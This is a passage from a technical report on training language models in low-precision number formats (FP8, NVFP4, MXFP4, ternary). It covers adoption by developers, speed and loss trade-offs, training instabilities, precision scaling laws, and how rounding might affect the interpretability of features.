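| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | NVFP4 | 120 billion (12 billion) | 25 trillion | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | FP8, almost certainly | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 |
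| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | NVFP4 | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | 6.6 |

The last column is a rough estimate that leaves out attention scores and other smaller computations. Each of the three matrix multiplications per layer takes one multiplication and one addition per active weight and token, so the total is about 6 × active parameters × tokens.

By this measure, Nemotron 3 Ultra took about nine times as much compute as NVIDIA's first NVFP4 model and twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. Among public runs, 4-bit training used more compute than the first big 8-bit run after 18 months. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes the model as the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training that NVIDIA knew of.

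NVIDIA's engineers also measured how much NVFP4 increased the model's loss. After 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, they copied the model, switched the copy to BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The average difference in loss was below 0.4 percent, less than NVIDIA had measured in smaller models. When training diverged at a late stage, the BF16 copy also diverged, so NVFP4 probably didn't cause the divergence.

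This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a still larger model in FP4, since the penalty doesn't seem to grow with scale. We learn less from it about the model's internals, because each copy had learned nearly everything in NVFP4 before the switch. The test can't show what a model trained in BF16 from the start would have looked like.

NVIDIA also sells the chips that make FP4 training fast, and it has an obvious interest in showing that the format works. A large run by a company that only buys such chips would be better evidence of demand. So far, most other work on FP4 training is on a smaller scale:

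- *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes on models with 8 billion and 31.6 billion parameters, trained on at most 1 trillion tokens.
- *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) and *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) are about the industry-standard format instead of NVIDIA's own. 
- *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3's full 671-billion-parameter design on 256 chips, but the experiments measure speed and memory use, and are not a complete training run.

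NVFP4 pretraining can also affect later models that aren't pretrained from scratch. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 Super from the weights of Nemotron 3 Super, then trained it on 1 trillion tokens to imitate the predictions of Nemotron 3 Ultra (a method called distillation). The new model therefore started with features that had formed in NVFP4, and it learned from a teacher also pretrained in NVFP4.

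Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has a more mixed history. Its weights come from Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA trained in BF16, but its teacher was Nemotron 3 Super. A researcher who wants a clean BF16 model for comparison will have to check both where a model's weights came from and what it learned from.

### The largest ternary models are conversions

Today's largest ternary models would have seemed large for any open model a few years ago, but their developers didn't train them in ternary from the start. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) examines 29 ternary models from seven families. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 whose makers rounded the weights to ternary values after training.

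The largest ternary model that Georganas and colleagues describe as trained from scratch is BitCPM-CANN, with 8 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the title of its technical report, cited by Sahai and colleagues. The TriLM family goes up to 3.9 billion parameters. Maple, with 20 billion, would be a larger example if its developers also trained it from scratch. However, it is a mixture-of-experts model, and only about 1 billion of its parameters are active for each token.

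More recent releases also start from existing models:

| Model | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Bonsai 2 | 27 billion | Qwen3.8 27B |
| Ternix-9B | 9 billion | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Whittle | 9 billion | Qwen3.5 |

*Ternix* (2026) describes one such conversion. The software divides each group of original weights by 1.4 times the group's root mean square, a measure of the weights' typical size, and limits the results to between −1.5 and 1.5. These results become the master weights for quantization-aware training, which begins after the model has learned most of its features.

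Converting a trained model seems to work well enough to make training a ternary one from scratch less attractive. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* (September 2026) reports that the ternary model keeps 98.2 percent of the original's benchmark performance and takes up 5.9 gigabytes. Business Matters' *Newcastle AI lab Literal Labs shrinks Alibaba model to 2GB with Whittle* (2026) reports that the British company Literal Labs made its model nine times smaller than Qwen3.5. The figures come from the companies themselves.

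Some evidence also suggests that a late switch to low precision produces better models. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) cites an earlier study, ParetoQ, which found that training in full precision for about 90 percent of the run and in low-bit precision for the rest worked better than low-bit training throughout. In the newer paper's own experiments, this schedule beat fully ternary training only when the second stage used an unusually high learning rate. Those models had only 60,000 parameters, and the researchers hadn't tuned the fully ternary model's learning rate, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

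Researchers who want to find out what kind of features form under ternary weights therefore have to study models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, unless Maple qualifies.

### Which formats do chips support?

Developers can adopt a short format for training only once chips can multiply numbers in that format quickly. NVIDIA's H100 introduced hardware support for FP8, with twice the peak rate of BF16, according to *low precision training*. But the H100 has no built-in support for giving each small block of numbers its own scale, so software has to apply the scales, which loses some of the added speed. The newer B200 supports block scales in hardware and adds support for MXFP8, MXFP4 and NVFP4.

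This sequence helps explain the dates in the table. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips of the H100's generation, which had no hardware support for floating-point formats shorter than FP8. A developer with many of these older chips can store or send numbers in FP4, but has to buy newer chips to multiply in it. Large developers don't replace all their chips at once, so FP4 training should spread more slowly than sales of the latest chips.

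NVIDIA argues in a developer post, *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*, that relying only on the 16-bit format BF16 "is no longer sufficient" as models and datasets grow. NVIDIA is no longer the only supplier of FP4 hardware, since AMD's MI355X also supports the format.

Some combinations of formats bring no extra speed yet. DeepSeek-V4's experts use FP4 weights with FP8 activations, and *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing chips process this pair at the same peak rate as two FP8 numbers. DeepSeek thinks future chips could in theory process the pair a third more efficiently. For now, the FP4 weights mainly save memory, which helps explain why DeepSeek introduced them late in training rather than during pretraining.

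Ternary training lacks hardware that would make it efficient. BitNet's developers hoped their results would lead to chips designed for ternary models, but these models still run on ordinary chips. Software by Georganas and colleagues at Intel stores ternary weights compactly and expands them to 8 or 16 bits before multiplying. This speeds up text generation because the processor reads less from memory. It would do little for pretraining, which processes many tokens at once and spends most of its time on multiplication.

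### What do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use?

Outsiders know little about how the leading closed developers train their models, and often don't know which chips they use. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of the hardware used to train about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They found none for more than 40 percent. They also cite Epoch AI's database, which lists training hardware for only 38 percent of notable closed models.

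OpenAI and Anthropic have both had public links to NVIDIA chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, but as Ríos and colleagues note, neither company discloses which hardware it used for which model. Google mostly trains on its own TPUs. If a developer named the chip, outsiders could rule out some formats. For example, a model trained entirely on H100s can't have used native FP4 for its main multiplications.

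OpenAI's open gpt-oss models are a partial exception to this secrecy, because the company disclosed that it post-trained them with MXFP4 weights. OpenAI therefore has experience with 4-bit formats, but this disclosure doesn't reveal which format it uses to pretrain its closed models.

It would still be surprising if none of the three pretrained in FP8. They spend more on compute than DeepSeek, so they have more to gain from the format, and DeepSeek's recipe has been public since 2024. Frontier developers were also among the first to switch in earlier format changes. The main counterargument is that a failed run would cost them more too, and a company with plenty of chips might pay extra for a format it trusts, but this argument is much weaker since DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

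Closed developers may be further along with FP4 than is publicly known, but the case for this is weaker because the hardware is newer and a developer that trains on chips from several makers would need a recipe that works on all of them. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's format, so a company with many TPUs or Trainium chips may prefer MXFP4 or stay with FP8 for longer.

### Forecast to the end of 2028

The probabilities below are judgments based on this evidence. "Frontier" means the leading developers' most capable models. "Format" means the number format used for most matrix multiplications in pretraining, except in the last row, where it means the format of the weights.

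| By the end of 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Formats of 8 bits or fewer account for most frontier pretraining compute | 90% |
| At least one frontier developer has pretrained a flagship model mostly in FP4 | 80% |
| FP4 accounts for most frontier pretraining compute | 40% |
| A frontier developer has pretrained a flagship model with ternary weights from the start | 3% |

More than half of frontier models may well be trained in FP8 already. Epoch AI's date of 2028 is for models in general, and frontier developers tend to adopt new formats earlier. An early crossover would be less likely if a developer that had used FP8 returned to BF16 for a later flagship, or if details of several closed training runs came out and most had used 16 bits.

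For FP4, adding the 18-month lag in public runs to Epoch AI's date for FP8 gives 2029 or 2030. Frontier developers could adopt it sooner, and the small loss penalty in Nemotron 3 Ultra makes that more likely. A large FP4 pretraining run by a developer that doesn't sell chips would be the most informative evidence. DeepSeek is the obvious candidate, because it already trains in FP8 and adapts its models to FP4 afterwards. If its next base model is still trained in FP8 even though it has access to FP4 hardware, the 40 percent estimate is too high. Chip speeds also matter, because the more a new chip's FP4 rate exceeds its FP8 and BF16 rates, the more training speed a developer gives up by staying with a longer format.

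Ternary weights will probably reach many more users through small converted models on phones and laptops. Developers are less likely to pretrain a frontier model with them, because that would add risk without making training much cheaper. This would change if a widely available chip trained ternary models much faster than FP4 ones, or if a ternary model with around 100 billion parameters, trained from scratch, matched an FP4 model trained on the same data.

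## What do labs gain from fewer bits, and what holds them back?

Training in 4 bits is about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as in BF16, well short of the fourfold gain expected from chip specifications. It also results in a slightly higher loss and a greater risk that training diverges.

### Why a fourfold peak becomes a 1.6-fold speed-up

According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA's GB200 chips multiply matrices twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in BF16, and four times as fast in FP4. On the newer GB300, FP4 is six times as fast as BF16. But these are peak rates for multiplication alone. NVIDIA also measured the speed of complete training steps, using Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

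| Format | Trillion operations per second, per chip | Measured speed-up | Peak speed-up (GB200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | – | – |
| FP8 | 1,547 | 1.33 | 2 |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 1.59 | 4 |

A simple model fits both results. Suppose that a share s of the BF16 training time goes into multiplications that become k times faster, and that everything else takes as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

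With s = 0.5, this gives a speed-up of 1.33 for FP8 and 1.60 for FP4. The GB300's higher FP4 rate would raise the latter to 1.71, and even infinitely fast multiplication would only double the training speed. In practice, training time doesn't divide this neatly, because multiplications rarely reach their peak rate and rounding adds work.

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) examines the work that FP4 adds before each multiplication. The software has to find the scales, round the numbers and arrange them in the order the chip needs, which differs between the forward and backward passes. It often writes intermediate results to memory and reads them back between these steps. NVFP4 adds a further delay because its table-wide scale depends on the largest value in the table.

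Hu merged many of these steps and trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Training ran at 18,800 tokens per second on each chip in BF16, 27,600 with NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software, and 37,900 with Hu's fastest version, about twice the BF16 rate. So better software can still speed up 4-bit training considerably on existing chips. Some remedies for rounding errors reduce this speedup because they need extra high-precision computation. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) warns that this extra computation can become a significant bottleneck at scale.

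### Memory, traffic and serving

The 32-bit master weights and optimizer averages limit how much memory training can save by using fewer bits. In the NVFP4 test, NVIDIA still saved enough to process twice as many sequences at a time on each chip, which contributed to the speed-up.

Traffic between chips shrinks even less. In NVIDIA's recipe, chips that share a layer combine their partial results in BF16, and weight gradients stay in FP32. The engineers list 4-bit communication as future work.

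The savings are larger when a finished model generates text, because reading weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. At 4.5 bits each, the 550 billion weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra would take about 310 gigabytes, compared with 1,100 in BF16. The loss in quality is modest but visible on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports scores of 53.9 for the NVFP4 version and 56.4 for the BF16 version. On a test of very long inputs, the scores are 94.0 and 94.7.

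A developer can get these savings without pretraining in 4 bits, by rounding the model later or adapting it to the rounding as DeepSeek does. But *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding after training does more damage to models trained on more tokens per parameter. Beyond a certain point, training on more data before rounding made the rounded model worse. Models trained in low precision lost less when rounded, which gives developers who plan to serve in 4 bits another reason to train in few bits.

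### How much worse does the model get?

NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in three formats. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 1.5 percent higher in NVFP4 and 2.5 percent higher in MXFP4.

Newer recipes have smaller gaps. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* combines the best parts of several earlier ones. *Metis* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each matrix into a few dominant components and a remainder, so the large components don't force a coarse scale on the rest. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends FP4 to attention and the optimizer.

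| Model | Tokens | Recipe | Loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1 trillion | MXFP4, NVIDIA | 2.5% |
| 8B | 1 trillion | NVFP4, NVIDIA | 1.5% |
| 8B | 1 trillion | NVFP4, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* | under 1.2% |
| 30B mixture of experts | 1 trillion | NVFP4, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* | under 0.81% |
| 8B | 160 billion | MXFP4, Hu | 2.11% |
| 8B | 160 billion | NVFP4 with last four blocks in BF16, Hu | 0.87% |
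| 3B | 64 billion | *Full-Stack FP4* | 0.84% |
| 8B | 100 billion | FP4, Cao and colleagues | 0.4% |
| 550B mixture of experts | 20 trillion | NVFP4, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | under 0.4% (estimate) |

Closing even these small gaps can take a lot of training. In NVIDIA's comparison, MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to close a gap of one percentage point with NVFP4. If each percentage point required the same proportional increase, closing a gap of 1.5 percent would take 1.36^1.5, or about 1.59, times as many tokens, which would cancel out the whole measured speed-up of NVFP4. Closing a gap of 0.4 percent would take only 13 percent more. These estimates are rough because the 36 percent figure comes from a single pair of formats.

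Benchmark scores suggest a smaller drop in quality, but they are noisy. When trained on one dataset, NVIDIA's Llama 3 8B models scored 45.98 in BF16 and 45.64 in NVFP4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When trained on another, the NVFP4 model scored slightly higher, at 52.83 against 52.73. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that most benchmark scores were higher in MXFP8 than in BF16, although the loss was slightly worse. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model, so the benchmarks probably can't reliably detect such small differences.

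The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra needs more care than the others because NVIDIA didn't train a second 550-billion-parameter model in BF16 for comparison. Instead, NVIDIA compared the run with the three copies it switched to BF16 during training. Such a switch had removed much of the loss penalty in earlier experiments, so NVIDIA uses the copies as stand-ins for a model trained in high precision.

Over the first 5 billion tokens after the switch, the gap was between 0.25 and 0.28 percent. After 74 billion tokens, it had risen to 0.33 and 0.34 percent in the two earlier copies. In the last copy it fell to 0.03 percent, probably because both versions were starting to diverge, which brought their losses together.

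This method could underestimate the gap. The copies had less than half a percent of the full run's tokens to recover from earlier rounding, and two of the three gaps had widened by the end. All three copies also branched off in the first 80 percent of training, and the gap can grow later. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, the gap to FP8 stayed below 1 percent for most of training but rose above 1.5 percent near the end, as the learning rate fell. Switching to BF16 for this final phase reduces the gap while keeping most of training in 4 bits.

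### Why do some runs diverge?

Anand and Su's team at Harvard's Kempner Institute trained nearly a thousand small language models with low-precision block-scaled formats such as MXFP8 (*Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, 2025). Training eventually became unstable with every combination of formats, especially for larger models trained for longer.

They traced part of the problem to the normalization weights, which rescale a vector after normalization and tend to cluster near 1. If all 32 weights in an MXFP8 block lie between 0.90 and 0.99, the standard rule sets the scale to 2⁻⁹, and dividing the weights by it gives numbers between 461 and 507. The largest value in E4M3 is 448, so the software clips all 32 weights to 448, which represents 0.875, and the differences between them are lost.

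The team also tested whether it could save a failing run, using a much simpler network that reliably crashed around step 5,100. Switching to 32 bits at step 4,500 prevented the crash, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it, apparently because the accumulated errors had already done lasting damage. Training of the language models became stable when the team kept activations in BF16 or rounded only in the forward pass.

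Large low-precision runs may still succeed despite these results. The team's largest models took about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA and DeepSeek also keep normalization in higher precision, which avoids the clipping problem.

FP4 training can also fail in other ways, sometimes late in a run. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, an 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens when every layer used NVFP4, even with the improved recipe. Keeping the last 15 percent of the network in BF16 prevented this. The ranking of the recipes also didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first. A lab therefore can't rely on short tests to choose a recipe for a large run.

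*Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, from engineers at the chipmaker AMD, deals with rounded weights that jump back and forth, a different problem from the clipping that Anand and Su found. When a master weight lies close to a rounding threshold, tiny updates can change which value it rounds to. Every 200 steps, AMD's software checks how far each rounded weight and its master weight have moved. If the rounded weight has moved more than four times as far, the software sets the master weight to the rounded value, which is away from the threshold.

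AMD tested this on a 20-billion-parameter model. MXFP4 needed 20 percent more steps than BF16 to reach a target loss without the fix, and 5 percent more with it. The runs simulated MXFP4 on chips that don't support it, so they don't show whether it speeds up training. They also covered only about 2 billion tokens, too few to show whether training stays stable over longer runs.

### Is there a smallest useful number of bits?

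Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. Kumar and colleagues added precision to such a formula after training 465 small models:

L = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/c))³

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments, except e, the base of natural logarithms. N_eff, the effective parameter count, is the size of the full-precision model that would do equally well. The exponent is 3 because weights, activations and the stored keys and values of attention each contribute one factor, and the researchers rounded all three to P bits.

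With c = 4, a round value chosen here for illustration, the formula gives:

| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Compute per effective parameter (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 0.73 |
| 6 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 15% | 1.21 |

The last column assumes that halving the bits halves the compute each multiplication takes. Eight bits is then the best choice in the table, because the compute saved outweighs the capacity lost. The best choice is the same for any amount of compute, since precision changes each parameter's effective capacity by the same factor in small and large models. Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits and warned against going below 4, where a model would need more than four times as many parameters. If a developer fixes the model's size in advance, the optimum rises with the amount of data.

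Better rounding methods soon lowered the optimum from the 7 to 8 bits found in earlier experiments. *QuEST* (2025) fitted a similar law to its own method and found that 4 bits was better than any longer format and slightly better than 3. The earlier optimum was therefore due to the rounding methods used, not a limit of neural networks.

Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, make a deeper change. In earlier laws, a larger model or more data can always make up for rounding. Kim and colleagues add two error terms, one for each pass, that never shrink:

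L = (A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D_eff^(−β))^g + ε_forward + ε_backward + E

D_eff is an effective number of training tokens, which rounding in the backward pass reduces, and g is another fitted constant.

One of their examples shows how an error can persist. Suppose the best value for a weight is 0.25, but the format allows only whole numbers. When the rounded weight is 0, the gradient pushes the master weight up, and when it is 1, the gradient pushes the master weight down three times as hard. The rounded weight ends up cycling through 1, 0, 0, 0. Its average is 0.25, but the average loss is higher than if it simply stayed at 0, and more training doesn't help.

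If some error never shrinks, it matters more as the other errors get smaller, so larger runs need more bits. Assuming speed-ups of 3 for NVFP4 and 1.8 for MXFP8, Kim and colleagues predict that the forward pass should move from NVFP4 to MXFP8 at around 10²⁰ operations, and the backward pass at around 5 × 10²². Between those two points, the best choice would be 8 bits for the forward pass and 4 bits for the backward pass. This would help interpretability, because the activations that researchers study come from the forward pass.

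Nemotron 3 Ultra used over a hundred times more compute than the higher of these thresholds, so by this law NVIDIA should have trained it in 8 bits. But the law comes from models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, and its constants may not hold at that scale. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that the gap between FP4 and BF16 shrank with compute in models of up to 324 million parameters. The gap could still level off above zero, which would leave a persistent error. The estimate for Nemotron 3 Ultra suggests that, with NVIDIA's recipe, any such error is at most a few tenths of a percent of the loss.

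None of this work establishes an absolute minimum number of bits. About 4 bits looks like the practical minimum with current methods, since QuEST gained nothing from going to 3. The best format for the largest runs could still be 8 bits.

### What would one large run in BF16 cost?

NVIDIA says training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of yottaflops (one yottaflop is 10²⁴ operations). The estimate below assumes 10²⁶ operations and the chip speeds that NVIDIA measured on Llama 3 8B. It also assumes that FP8 needs the same number of tokens as BF16 to reach the same loss, and that closing an NVFP4 loss gap takes 36 percent more tokens for each percentage point of the gap.

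| Format | Extra tokens | Million chip-hours | Days on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | – | 23.8 | 99 |
| FP8 | – | 18.0 | 75 |
| NVFP4, ignoring the loss gap | – | 15.0 | 63 |
| NVFP4, gap of 0.4% | 13% | 17.0 | 71 |
| NVFP4, gap of 1.5% | 59% | 23.8 | 99 |

A lab that stayed in BF16 would need about 33 percent more chip time than with FP8, and 40 percent more than with a good NVFP4 recipe. That is an extra 6 or 7 million chip-hours, or roughly four more weeks on 10,000 chips. If the number of chips and the deadline were fixed, the lab would have to train 25 to 29 percent less.

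The true figure could be quite different from this estimate, which leaves out failed runs and engineering work. Chip time is also divided differently in large mixture-of-experts models than in a small dense one. Better software would increase the extra chip time BF16 needs. If NVFP4 ran twice as fast as BF16 with a gap of only 0.4 percent, BF16 would need about 77 percent more chip time than NVFP4. But Hu's MXFP4 version, though nearly twice as fast as BF16, had a gap of 2.11 percent, and closing it would use up almost all the time saved.

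Under the same assumptions, a lab that gave up only FP4 and trained in FP8 would need 6 percent more chip time than with the good NVFP4 recipe, but less than with the weaker one. A safety rule on training formats would therefore add much less chip time if it allowed FP8.

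## How could fewer bits make a model harder or easier to read?

Rounding can add noise to a feature, erase it, or reduce the number of features a model can represent. It also gives developers a reason to train outliers away, which changes the activations themselves. The effect of rounding depends heavily on outliers, because a block without them usually has a scale fine enough to keep weak features readable.

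### Rounding as noise

Suppose a computer rounds every coordinate of an activation vector to the nearest multiple of s. The error in each coordinate lies between −s/2 and s/2. If all errors in that range are equally likely, the average error is zero and its variance is the average of e² over the range:

Var(e) = (1/s) ∫ e² de = s²/12

A researcher reads a feature by projecting the vector onto the feature's direction u, which has length 1. The rounding errors add u₁e₁ + u₂e₂ + … to the reading. If they are independent, their variances add up:

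Var(reading) = (u₁² + u₂² + …) × s²/12 = s²/12

The sum in brackets is 1 because u has length 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of s/√12, or about 0.29s, for any direction and any number of dimensions.

Now take a feature that is either absent or present with strength 1. The researcher counts it as present if the reading exceeds 0.5.

| Step | Standard deviation of the noise | Wrong readings | Readings to average for equal accuracy |
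|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.03% | 1 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 33% | 64 |

Averaging N readings divides the noise by √N, which gives the last column. This kind of noise makes a model harder to inspect in the sense that a researcher needs more data to reach the same finding.

Both step sizes can occur in practice. FP4's smallest step is 0.5 at a scale of 1 and 4 at a scale of 8, the scale that an outlier of 60 produced in the earlier MXFP4 example. But an outlier makes the steps coarser only in its own block. If one block of 32 has steps of 4 and the other 4,064 coordinates have steps of 0.5, the noise for a feature spread evenly over the whole vector is only 0.18. Noise would matter much only if the feature sat mostly in blocks with outliers, or if most blocks had an outlier.

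Noise during training could also change which features form. The model's own layers have to read features through that noise, so training may favor features strong enough to stand out from it, which would also be easier for researchers to read. This is a conjecture, and some theory suggests the opposite. Shi and colleagues describe work on small networks in which noise helped keep several features on the same neuron, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

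### When rounding deletes a feature

The derivation assumed that errors are unrelated to the signal. That assumption fails when all the values are small compared with the step. A feature of strength 1 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates contributes only 1/64 to each. If no other feature is present and the step is 0.5, every coordinate rounds to 0 and the feature disappears. Averaging more readings doesn't help, because the error is the same each time. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) contrasts this underflow with clipping, which shrinks an outlier but doesn't remove it.

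Other features sharing the same coordinates usually prevent this. Suppose they have already spread the values evenly between the rounding thresholds. Adding 0.016 to each coordinate then pushes about 3 percent of them, or 128, over a threshold, and each of these changes by a full 0.5. The reading along the feature's direction rises by

128 × 0.5 × 1/64 = 1

which is the feature's exact strength. Almost every coordinate is slightly wrong, but the errors cancel in the sum. The other features do the same job here as the random numbers in stochastic rounding.

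This masking works only if the other features spread the values widely enough. NVFP4's smallest step is one twelfth of the largest magnitude in the block, so the masking depends on how far that magnitude exceeds the others in the block. The table shows the average share of a weak feature that survives if the other values follow a normal distribution.

| Largest magnitude ÷ standard deviation of the rest | Smallest step ÷ standard deviation | Share of the weak feature that survives |
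|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | about 100% |
| 24 | 2 | 99% |
| 48 | 4 | 43% |
| 96 | 8 | 0.2% |

The first row describes a typical block of 16 normally distributed values. Weak features begin to vanish from a block only when it contains an outlier more than about 24 times as large as the typical variation around it. Some outliers are far larger. *TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) measured activations above 1,000 in most layers of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Normalization can shrink such values before the rounding, so we can't tell how much gets lost from measurements of the residual stream alone.

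Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, measured the share of numbers that became exactly 0 during NVFP4 training of two models with 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters. It was about 6.5 to 8.5 percent for weights and 5 to 20 percent for activations, with a worst case above 20 percent. Most of these zeros are to be expected from rounding. In a block of 16 normally distributed numbers, about 7 percent would round to 0. About 12 percent would under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found that a Laplace distribution fits the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well. We therefore can't infer from a count of zeros how many features are gone.

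The position of the outliers matters more. Dong and colleagues found that outliers drift between coordinates early in training and later settle in a few fixed ones, called hot channels. About 5 to 8 percent of channels caused more than 60 percent of the rounding error. Values that share a block with a hot channel are repeatedly rounded in coarse steps. A model trained in FP4 might learn to keep weak but useful features out of these blocks, so deletion would do little damage. A model rounded only after training would have no chance to adapt.

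*Four Over Six* (2025) simulated NVFP4 rounding in Llama-3.1-8B and traced most of the harm to scaled values near 5, which the format must round to 4 or 6. These experiments suggest that small values aren't the main problem for overall accuracy. But accuracy averaged over ordinary text is little help in detecting damage to a weak feature that matters on a few inputs, such as a sign of deception.

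Deletion can be much more severe inside attention. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) examined long reasoning texts, where attention spreads over so many tokens that most probabilities are tiny. Under plain NVFP4, nearly 90 percent of the blocks of attention probabilities had a largest value below about 0.006, so small that the block's scale rounded to 0. The model then ignored every token in those blocks. Rescaling the probabilities and changing how the software sets the block scale lowered the cutoff by a factor of 24. NVIDIA's and DeepSeek's training recipes avoid the problem by computing attention scores in higher precision.

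Deletion would hinder interpretability in a large FP4 model only if an important feature is weak, it lies mostly in blocks with very large outliers, and the model does not move it elsewhere. Even then, the feature would remain in the 16-bit residual stream, where a researcher could mistake it for something the next layer uses.

### Do fewer bits leave room for fewer features?

A network's weights have to specify everything it computes, and fewer bits can specify less. Adler and Shavit (2024) use this fact in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* to prove a limit on the number of features a network can compute.

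One of their tasks is to rearrange m inputs. The same network must be able to produce any order if it gets the right weights. There are m! orders, each needs a different setting of the weights, and B bits allow only 2^B settings. Therefore

B ≥ log₂(m!) ≈ m log₂ m

For 1,000 inputs this comes to about 8,530 bits. The network needs at least 534 weights if each has 16 bits, 2,133 if each has 4 bits, and 5,382 if they are ternary. A similar bound holds for networks that make some errors, and for networks that compute many pairwise ANDs, each of which is a new feature that is present only when two given features are both present.

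With a fixed number of bits per weight, a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features in these tasks. That is far fewer than the exponential number of nearly perpendicular directions available for storing features in the same space, because computing new features from stored ones uses up weights.

A 4-bit model probably has more than a quarter as many features as a 16-bit model of the same size. The number of features would shrink in proportion to the bits only if the 16-bit model used all its bits, and Adler and Shavit's own construction gets close to the limit with a small, constant average number of bits per weight. Recent NVFP4 models also come within about 1 percent of the BF16 loss, which would be unlikely if they were missing three quarters of the features.

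Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how a network can work with very coarse weights. In their construction, each neuron has a weight of 1 for a small random set of inputs and 0 for all others, and it activates when at least two inputs in its set are present. Averaging all the neurons connected to both feature A and feature B shows whether both features are present. Other features sometimes activate a few of these neurons, but this has little effect on an average over many.

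This design gets its precision from many neurons instead of finely graded weights, so each AND depends on many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many ANDs. If training in few bits pushed real models toward such solutions, researchers would have to trace larger circuits to explain the same behavior.

This remains a conjecture. The proof with weights of 0 and 1 assumes that each input feature has its own coordinate. When the input features are already in superposition, the construction multiplies these weights by another matrix, and the resulting weights take many different values. Hänni and colleagues therefore don't show that two values are enough in the case most like a language model. Both papers also study yes-or-no features in idealized networks, and training may find other solutions.

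If fewer bits leave a model short of capacity, the effect on how easy it is to read also depends on how the developer responds. If the model stays the same size, it may lose its least useful features, leaving researchers fewer to find. If the developer adds parameters to restore performance, the same features may spread over more weights. Adding parameters seems more likely because developers care about performance, but the loss gaps are small, so they probably won't have to add many.

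Activations have much more spare capacity. Shi and colleagues note that a vector can represent only a limited number of messages if each coordinate has a limited number of distinguishable values. FP4 has 15 different values, or about 3.9 bits, so 4,096 coordinates could distinguish messages of up to 16,000 bits even with a single fixed scale. Identifying which 300 features are active out of 34 million, the size of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, takes only about 5,500 bits. This count ignores how strongly each feature is active, and a simple method might not be able to read the message. Still, the spare capacity makes it unlikely that rounding activations to 4 bits would make a model lose most of its features.

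### Why do outliers line up with coordinates?

Outliers make low-precision training harder, so developers have more reason to change them than any other property of activations. Whether changing them would help interpretability depends on what purpose they serve and why they occur in particular coordinates.

In theory, the coordinates of the residual stream shouldn't matter. Rotating every vector in the stream, and undoing the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, would leave the model's function unchanged. A feature should therefore be as likely to point in one direction as in any other. If some coordinates are still special, researchers say the model has a privileged basis.

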